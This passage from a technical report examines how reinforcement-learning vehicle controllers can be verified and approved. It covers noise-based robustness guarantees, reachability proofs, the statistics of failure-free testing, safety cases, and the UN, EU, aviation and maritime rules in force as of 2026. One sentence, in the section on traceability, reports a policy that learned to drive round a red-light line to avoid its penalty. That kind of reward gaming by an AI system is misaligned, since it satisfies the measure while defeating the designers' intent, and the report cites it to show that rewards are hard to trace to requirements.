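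### Guaranteeing the total reward

One way to guarantee a controller's real reward is to prove, at every step of a run, that no permitted error changes the action. The run then goes exactly as it would without errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a few steps remain unproved, the guarantee requires simulating every combination of actions at those steps. With three possible actions at each of 20 unproved steps, that is about 3.5 billion runs. The approach also fails for continuous actions, because almost any error changes them slightly.

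Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by guaranteeing the result of the whole run. They deliberately add random noise to every observation before the policy receives it, both in training and in use. An attacker's error then has to compete with the noise, and if it is small by comparison, it can shift the probabilities only slightly. Let p be the success rate with the noise but no attacker. Under attack, the success rate is at least

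Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. B is the upper limit on the square root of the sum of the squares of the attacker's errors over the whole run.

| Success rate without attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 74% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 86% |

The guarantee holds against an attacker who watches the run and saves the whole budget for the critical moment. It doesn't depend on the network's internal workings.

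The budget is small for a long journey, however. Suppose a car adds noise of σ = 6 m to its distance readings, and B equals σ. The attacker can then falsify one reading by 6 m. Four such errors would require a budget of 2σ. If the attacker spreads a budget of σ evenly over a 20-minute drive with ten decisions a second, each error can be only 5.5 cm. Kumar and colleagues had the same problem with the video game Pong, where they obtained useful guarantees for a single round but not for a full game. More noise would allow a larger budget, but the car would have to drive with less accurate readings.

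Each guarantee also rests on 10,000 runs and holds with 95 per cent confidence. By the formula that Kumar and colleagues use for graded rewards, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 runs and 14 points with 100. A team would normally need a simulator to collect 10,000 runs, and the guarantee then covers false observations in that simulator but not errors in how it models wind or drag.

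Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games and two simple control tasks. In single-round Pong and pole balancing, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward unprotected policies earned under an actual attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes calculating the bound on average reward directly by optimisation.

### Following every possible state

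Proving that a vehicle stays safe requires a model of how it moves as well as the network. Closed-loop reachability follows a whole set of states through both:

1. Start with every state the vehicle might be in.
2. Bound the actions that the network could choose in those states.
3. Use the vehicle model to enclose every state that those actions and the permitted disturbances could lead to.
4. Check whether the new set contains an unsafe state, then repeat from step 2.

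Suppose a car approaching a stationary obstacle makes a decision every half second, and the bounds show that the network brakes at between 3 and 4 m/s² at every step.

| Time | Possible speeds | Possible gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 to 10.2 m/s | 30.0 to 31.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 8.0 to 8.7 m/s | 25.3 to 26.5 m |
| 1.0 s | 6.0 to 7.2 m/s | 21.3 to 23.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 4.0 to 5.7 m/s | 18.1 to 20.5 m |
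| 2.0 s | 2.0 to 4.2 m/s | 15.6 to 19.0 m |
| 2.5 s | 0 to 2.7 m/s | 13.9 to 18.5 m |

The car cannot hit the obstacle within 2.5 seconds. Meanwhile the range of possible gaps has grown from 1 m to 4.6 m.

Some of the states in these ranges are impossible. A car that ends up 13.9 m away must have braked gently throughout, so it is still moving at 2.7 m/s. The ranges in the table also include a stopped car at that distance. The next calculation has to include the network's response to that impossible state, which can widen the set further. Over a long horizon, the set may grow until it overlaps the obstacle, even though the real car is safe.

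Verification tools limit this growth by using shapes that represent how speed and gap depend on each other. Kaulen and colleagues describe two tools, CORA and NNV, that can analyse a network together with the system it controls. CORA uses zonotopes, which are boxes with slanted sides, and NNV uses more flexible shapes called star sets. For the competition's questions about networks alone, NNV first runs simulations to look for a counterexample, then tries loose bounds, then tighter ones, and finally an exact calculation where possible.

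A proof that covers the first 2.5 seconds of operation does not guarantee anything after that. To extend it indefinitely, an engineer can show that all the states reached after some time lie inside the set of starting states, so the same argument applies again. Another way is to find a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that falls at every step. The α,β-CROWN team reports a technique that cut the time needed to verify Lyapunov functions that are neural networks by more than half.

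The number of inputs and decisions can be a bigger obstacle to a proof than the size of the network. MonoRace's policy has 192 hidden units, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network, but it has 24 inputs instead of five and acts 500 times a second. A proof for its fastest race would have to follow the set of possible states through about 8,300 decisions.

### What a proof assumes

The ACAS Xu proofs cover networks that take five numbers as input, such as distance and speed. When the input comes from a camera, someone must first define which images the proof covers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a framework for verifying convolutional networks, the usual type for images, but a solver cannot determine which images show a pedestrian 20 m away in rain. A limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't capture the effects of rain or glare. Everett and colleagues could handle images from Pong because they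 knew that the attacker only moved the ball down by a few pixels, so the software could check every possible position. Road scenes can vary in too many ways to check each one.

An engineer can instead let the camera software estimate positions and base the proof on an assumed limit on the error in those estimates. The engineer then needs separate evidence for that limit. For sensors with normally distributed noise, Everett and colleagues suggest allowing for two standard deviations, which covers 95 per cent of readings. If the errors are independent, a sensor that reports ten times a second will still have an error above that limit about once every two seconds.

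A reachability proof also needs evidence that the vehicle model is accurate. The first simulator for the Kingfisher boat left out the delay in reversing its thrusters, so a proof based on that model could have been mathematically correct and still wrong about where the boat would go. Adding the delay requires tracking previous commands, which makes the reachable sets larger and the proof harder.

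A network can also satisfy a proven property without making the vehicle safe. The proof that the ACAS Xu networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead does not rule out advice to turn in the wrong direction. Katz and colleagues did not establish whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions, which would require a proof about both aircraft's movements. Properties that cover only what the vehicle must not do are also insufficient. A car that never moves satisfies "never hit a stationary obstacle", so the properties must also require it to reach its destination.

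## From test results to permission to operate

A robotics paper reports what a controller did in a set of trials. A body that approves vehicles has to judge what the controller will do over years of use by people who did not design it, so it asks for evidence that few papers contain. Suppose the makers of the waste-collecting Kingfisher boat wanted to sell it to harbours:

| What the approving body needs | Example for the boat | What the published trials supply |
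|---|---|---|
| Operating domain, the stated conditions of use | Daylight, waves up to a set height, no swimmers | Bottle collection on one day, in areas without obstacles |
| Hazard analysis, a list of ways to cause harm | Hitting a kayak, catching the net in another boat's propeller | Missed targets and energy use |
| Traceable requirements, which link each hazard to a test | "Stops at least 5 m from any kayak", and the trial that shows it | A success is a pass within 15 cm of the target |
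| Independent testing | An outsider picks the conditions | The team chose its own |
| Change control | New tests whenever the network or a thruster changes | Results for particular networks on one boat |
| Monitoring in service | Logs of near misses, a duty to report accidents | Nothing after the trials |

Traceability is especially difficult for a learned controller. In conventional aircraft software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. With reinforcement learning, engineers turn the requirement into a reward, and the network learns whatever behaviour earns it. Sisask and colleagues penalised their policy for crossing a line at a red light, and it learned to drive round the line.

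### How much failure-free testing shows

If each trial has a chance p of failure, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When no trial has failed, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because ln 20 is 2.996. The same rule works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate.

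| Target | Clean hours needed | One vehicle, day and night | 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The usual target for a failure that would destroy a large airliner is one in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers combine measured failure rates of parts with an analysis of backups to show that they meet this target, rather than trying to show it by flying. For software, they rely on a strictly controlled development process.

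A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so meeting the 100,000-hour target would take 474,000 hours. Test hours count only for the version of the network that was tested, and retraining it restarts the count unless the team can show that the old results still apply. A large fleet finishes sooner, but its hours may not be independent. For example, if the network cannot cope with low sun, a thousand cars in one city will all have that problem on the same evening.

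For cars, the obvious comparison is with human drivers. In 2024 about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show a lower rate from a death-free record alone, a self-driving car would have to drive 250 million miles (400 million km). A car as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing this. A car twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance, and one ten times as safe would have a 74 per cent chance.

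A test that compares death rates, instead of requiring no deaths, takes even more driving. If the car's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, a fleet would need about 12 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of showing an improvement at the usual confidence level. Testing for less serious events takes much less driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a human rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. At that rate, 2.5 million km without such a crash would be enough to show that the car crashes no more often than human drivers. It would not establish the death rate, because fatal crashes can have different causes from minor ones.

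### Building a safety case

Since few teams can drive or fly that far, approving bodies increasingly ask for a safety case, which breaks one large claim into smaller ones that a team can test or analyse separately. The new UN rules on automated driving call for a safety case instead of setting a single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

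Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car hits a stationary obstacle less than once in a million hours. Its safety case (with invented numbers) could rest on these claims:

1. In the stated operating domain, the learned policy proposes a dangerous action less than once in 100 hours.
2. The run-time filter fails to correct fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those actions.
3. Whatever makes the policy fail does not also make the filter fail.

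Multiplying the two rates gives one collision in a million hours. Direct testing would take three million clean hours. The team can test the policy's claim in 300 hours without a dangerous proposal, and the filter's claim with 30,000 dangerous proposals that it corrects every time. (The two bounds hold together with about 90 per cent confidence, not 95.)

The argument depends mostly on claim 3, and neither test supports it. Suppose one dangerous proposal in 1,000 comes from a frozen distance sensor that also misleads the filter. This fault alone would cause a collision every 100,000 hours, ten times as often as the manufacturer claims. A reviewer should therefore look first at what the policy and the filter share, such as sensors, power supply and assumptions about braking.

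A safety case can also use formal proofs, as well as accelerated tests that estimate how often rare situations end in a crash. Each method has its own assumptions, which the safety case has to state and support. Otherwise a weak argument can look thorough just because the document is long.

### When simulated hours count

Gigaflow's 9,500 years of simulated driving equal about 83 million hours. If simulated hours counted as much as real ones, a failure-free test of that length would support a claim of less than one failure per 28 million hours.

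Simulated hours count as evidence about a real car only as far as the simulator predicts reality. Suppose a camera fault causes a real crash once in 50,000 hours and the simulator does not model that fault. The simulated car could drive for a billion hours without revealing it. The 3/n bound would still hold for the simulated car, but not for the real one.

Matched trials can only partly validate a simulator. Even if it correctly predicts the outcome of 300 real trials, it may still be wrong about 1 per cent of others, which is far too high an error rate to support a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours. Engineers therefore have to check the simulator's parts against measurements, such as stopping distance on wet roads, actuator delay, and the size and duration of sensor errors. They also have to state where the simulator stops being reliable. The matched Kingfisher trials show why both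 checks matter, because the simulator exposed the faulty policy but understated how often it would miss.

Regulators have begun to write such checks into law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes criteria for judging simulation results. The UN rules on driver assistance, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), have an annex on the credibility of the software used for virtual tests. For the new UN rules on automated driving, the European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) lets assessors run their confirmatory tests in simulation, but those tests should stay within what the software can represent.

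In comments on the draft global rules, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, called the simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive" because some cover the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that the draft did not define how much validation is sufficient. The second objection is more serious, because a team with qualified staff can still have a simulator that leaves out a two-second thruster delay. A stated limit on prediction error would give the team something to measure.

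### Roads: new UN rules, not yet in force

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle standards adopted two regulations for fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations of this kind. The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

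Regulation 185 does not bind anyone yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, it enters into force around 30 January 2027. The global technical regulation takes effect more slowly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text and has to give notice if it cannot adopt it.

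Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The safety management system is the manufacturer's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks.

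Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's summary, explains that the performance standard is that of a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that nobody has defined how to measure such a driver. Without a numerical standard, a manufacturer cannot work out how many incident-free kilometres it needs. The Alliance also objects to a draft clause saying that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because no amount of testing can show that a system will never cause one. It would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk. It nevertheless supported adopting the global regulation.

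Regulation 185 still has gaps. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a British paper from September 2026 found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching method of assessment, and some methods have no matching requirement. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in November the forum's working party submitted guidance on how to apply both texts, including how to structure a safety case.

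Some national and regional rules are further ahead. The EU regulation of 2022 already binds manufacturers that seek EU approval for fully automated vehicles. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, in July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The standard covers self-driving cars that may ask a person to take over, and those that don't need anyone to do so. If the person does not respond, the car must stop safely, at the roadside where possible. In the United States, NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027.

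The UN rules are technology-neutral, so a manufacturer can seek approval for a policy trained by reinforcement learning and faces no requirements specific to that method. A paper from the UN forum, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists reinforcement learning among the methods in automotive AI. It states that regulated safety systems do not learn in the field, and that the manufacturer has to validate and assess a retrained system again as a new version. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that updates not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. The network's weights are therefore effectively fixed between approved versions.

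A controller can adapt even when its weights are frozen. The student network on the 31.5-gram drone estimated a new payload in flight with fixed weights because its training had covered many payloads. A team can test such a network before approval, but if a network keeps learning on the road, the team cannot test in advance what it will become.

The same policy may also need new evidence in a different vehicle. Britain has proposed looking at whether automated driving systems could be approved as separate units, as tyres are. According to the British paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this could avoid repeated assessments, but the requirements are hard to divide between supplier and carmaker. They are especially hard to divide for a learned controller, because the policy depends on the brakes, steering and delays it trained with.

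**Voluntary standards.** Several industry standards help manufacturers assemble the evidence. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, as when a working camera fails to pick out a pedestrian in glare. Most failures of a learned policy fall under ISO 21448, because the network runs as built and still chooses a bad action. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 lists what the safety case for an autonomous product should address. None of these standards is a law, but a regulator or a customer can ask manufacturers to follow them.

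A UN working group on AI drew up a catalogue of risks using ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the April 2026 version lists 23 risks, from specification to use on the road, including training data that no longer match reality and tests that cover too few conditions.

**Monitoring after approval.** In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of warning signs that might show a problem before people are hurt. The study used US driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the measure would pick out the crash about 88 per cent of the time. But normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most of the moments it flags would be harmless.

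### Aircraft: reinforcement learning comes later

Aviation has no finished standard for certifying machine learning. In 2021, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, published a statement of concerns titled *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the committee concluded existing standards were not adequate for AI in safety-critical systems and the industry would need new ways to show compliance.

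The committee has been writing the missing standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The committee has concentrated on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers, and on networks that don't change after training.

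The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first proposal for AI rules in 2025. It covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data without given answers. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal is also limited to systems that assist people or work with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out this rulemaking task and bases it on the agency's earlier *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which deals with networks whose training ends before approval.

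EASA probably has a practical reason for leaving reinforcement learning until later. With supervised learning, a reviewer can check whether the training examples cover the operating domain and are labelled correctly. A reinforcement learner generates its own training data and has no list of correct actions to check, so the reviewer has to examine the simulator, the reward and the range of training conditions instead.

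In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, a non-binding plan of work. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that continue to learn, and it starts with the first kind, which is simpler. The controller that learned to fly a Cessna Citation during the flight is an example of the second, harder kind. Its developers could list the outcomes of 36 trials, but the control law was different in each.

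The rules are lighter for small drones. In the EU, a drone under 25 kg can fly without prior authorisation as long as it stays below 120 m and away from crowds, and a remote pilot keeps it in sight and can take over. Most of the drones in the wind and racing studies are under the weight limit. Such flights are a good way to gather evidence, but permission to make them does not mean the controller has been approved.

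### Ships and submersibles

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*). Under the code, these ships should be as safe as conventional ones, and existing safety conventions still apply. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026).

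DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that the code is goal-based, meaning it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves the owner to show how. A learned controller can therefore qualify in principle, but the country where the ship is registered has to judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether a retrained network needs a new assessment. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* reports that an advanced draft defined an autonomous ship as one whose systems were "designed and proved" to work without human help. How to prove this for a neural network is still an open question.

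Classification societies, which inspect ships on behalf of owners, insurers and governments, set some of the detailed requirements. DNV, one of the largest, has rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships and a recommended practice for systems that use AI. An owner who wants DNV's classification must agree by contract to follow the rules.

The IMO code is for surface cargo ships, so it does not cover submersibles such as the BlueROV2. It was also written for ships much larger than a 36 kg boat that collects bottles. Operators of such vehicles depend on local harbour rules and on what their insurers will accept.

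The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Rule or standard | Is it binding? | Reinforcement learning | Training after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Not before late January 2027 | Allowed, no special requirements | Only as a new version, assessed again |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Same approval as other methods | Changes go back to the approving authority |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Voluntary | Open to any method | Changes need new evidence |
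| EASA proposals | No | To follow later | Not covered |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Work has centred on supervised learning | Work has centred on fixed networks |
| FAA roadmap | No | No separate rules | A later problem |
| IMO code | Voluntary until 2032 | No set method | For the approving country to judge |

### Reinforcement learning in commercial service

Operators publish little about the software in their vehicles, so it is hard to tell how much of the driving or flying relies on DRL. The clearest case is Loon, a company that supplied internet access from stratospheric balloons until 2021 and used a DRL policy to keep them near their targets. The policy could only raise a balloon, lower it or hold its altitude, so it steered by moving the balloon between winds blowing in different directions. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues tested the policy for 39 days over the Pacific and found that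 it outperformed the previous controller. Separate software kept the balloon within its altitude and power limits.

In 2022, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, published a method that combines imitation of human drivers with SAC, using more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving. In simulation, the combination had 38 per cent fewer failures than imitation alone in the most dangerous test scenarios. The paper does not show what software the taxis run. Waymo has since said that it uses reinforcement learning in simulation to improve its driving models, with separate checks on the paths they propose.

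In both cases, reinforcement learning is one part of a larger system, whereas MonoRace's network commanded the motors directly. The learned controllers that flew fighter aircraft also stayed within existing safety limits, and they remain in test programmes.

### Can existing methods be extended?

Some regulators and engineers think existing assurance methods can cover learned controllers. A frozen network with its randomness switched off gives the same output for the same input. Approving bodies already accept parts whose inner workings they don't examine, if the complete vehicle meets its requirements and the manufacturer controls changes.

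The Netherlands put forward a version of this view in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, manufacturers would add an AI management system to their existing safety, cybersecurity and update procedures. The system would govern data, training, testing, changes and monitoring. Regulators would not need AI tests for each product or a new approval for every model update.

An audit of procedures is not enough for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The same procedure gives different results with different training seeds, so each network that goes into a vehicle needs its own tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues more broadly that regulating a manufacturer's processes does not set a minimum level of safety.

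Others think that learned control needs new kinds of evidence, a position the SAE and EUROCAE committee took for aircraft. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run, and they treat code that no test has reached as a warning sign. Full code coverage is almost no evidence of how a neural network will behave. A few inputs can run every line of the network's code, because the code only multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and even a small network has far too many combinations of active and inactive units to test.

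Japan has raised similar concerns about cars in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of Japan's October 2026 paper, the decisions of such systems are hard to understand, their results are hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan proposes to identify the issues before deciding whether these systems need their own requirements.

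The disagreement matters least where a simple, trusted component can prevent the harm. If a filter with its own distance sensor can stop a car before it hits any obstacle, the approving body can examine the filter by established methods and only needs to know how often the policy relies on it. This approach fails when no simple component can check the decision, such as whether a shape at the roadside is a child about to run out. The evidence then has to come from the network itself, and approving bodies have no agreed measure of how much is enough.
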